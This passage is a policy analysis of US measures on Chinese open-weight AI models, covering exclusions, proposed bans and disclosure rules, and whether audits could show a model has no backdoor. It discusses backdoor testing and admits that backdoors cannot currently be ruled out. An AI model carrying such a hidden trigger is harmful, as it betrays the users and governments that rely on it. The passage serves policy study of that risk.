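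On 4 August the White House told American AI companies that Chinese open-weight models would not be part of the scheme, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg for a report in The Straits Times. The exclusion spares Moonshot a burden but also denies it a chance to show good results. CAISI can still test Chinese models on its own initiative, as it did with K3.

Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposes allowing any model that passes safety tests into the American market, regardless of origin, and barring any that fails. China already requires developers to pass its own content checks before offering a model to the public, so it could not easily object in principle. Ideally, a neutral international agency would eventually do the testing under this proposal.

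Its proposed tests cover hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control, so they would not help an honest developer prove that it had planted nothing, and neither would DeepSeek's release policy.

The rival article in Just Security proposes testing for backdoors, among other things. It would base restrictions on the law that Commerce used against Kaspersky. One version would name particular companies, such as Moonshot, because of their ties to Chinese security services. The other would follow a January 2025 rule on internet-connected cars, which covers certain technology from any supplier under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. Test results would help decide which models and uses the restrictions cover. The article estimates that a robust testing programme would cost $60 million a year, though backdoors would be the hardest item on its list to measure.

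Congress is considering bans that depend on origin alone. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes two:

- The China FIREWALL Act, which two members of the House introduced on 1 October, would stop the federal government from using models by "foreign entities of concern" or software that relies on them.
- Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would ban the models of ten named Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, from the Pentagon. It would also cover models that others have substantially derived from them by further training, compression or copying their outputs.

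The rule on derived models would rule out an approach that looked promising earlier. Even if a trusted Japanese company retrained Qwen under full inspection, the Pentagon could not use the retrained model.

By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Congress was still working on the final text at the start of December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November, so bills that do not pass this year may have to start again under different leaders.

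Two Republican committee chairmen published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese AI. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that they want to extend the DeepSeek restrictions to other Chinese developers and to remove Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

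The administration has considered a milder step for private companies, which is to make them disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, citing Reuters, reports that the aim is to deter companies through publicity. As of early December, no such rule seems to exist, and no general ban prevents private American companies from using Chinese weights.

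### Which policies leave room for a signal

Whether a developer gains anything from an audit or a proof of training depends on what the policy asks:

| Policy | What decides the outcome | Could a signal change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion of a named company | A state's power over the company | Slightly, through exceptions and reviews |
| Ban on models from certain countries | Where the developer is based | Only if the rule allows exceptions |
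| Voluntary tests that leave out Chinese open weights | Nothing, since they cannot take part | No |
| Compulsory disclosure by users | How customers react | Yes, if customers know of the evidence |
| Market access for models that pass tests | The test results | Yes, for whatever the tests cover |
| No rule, as for most private buyers today | The buyer's own judgement | Yes |

Bans by country can allow exceptions. The rule on connected cars lets a company apply to make a forbidden sale if it can show how it would control the risk. A similar clause for AI could let a power company apply to use one version of Qwen, identified by its digital fingerprint, on computers with no outside connection. An audit of that version would then be relevant, and approval would not extend to the next one. This would address the worry about future government orders to Alibaba better than approving or rejecting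 the company as a whole.

The agreement on auditors suggests how to write such a clause. Officials would have to say in advance what evidence they need, who judges it and by when. They would also have to let their own inaction count in the developer's favour, or at least not against it, to avoid repeating what happened to DJI. But the PCAOB could easily tell whether it had seen the files, whereas nobody can currently prove that a model has no backdoor, so a government would have to accept a stated detection rate instead.

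The US government also has complaints that no evidence about backdoors would resolve. It accuses Chinese developers of copying American models and using banned chips. Some officials also fear that cheap Chinese models will make American companies dependent on China. Convincing proof of honesty could add to their concern, because more companies would then use the models.
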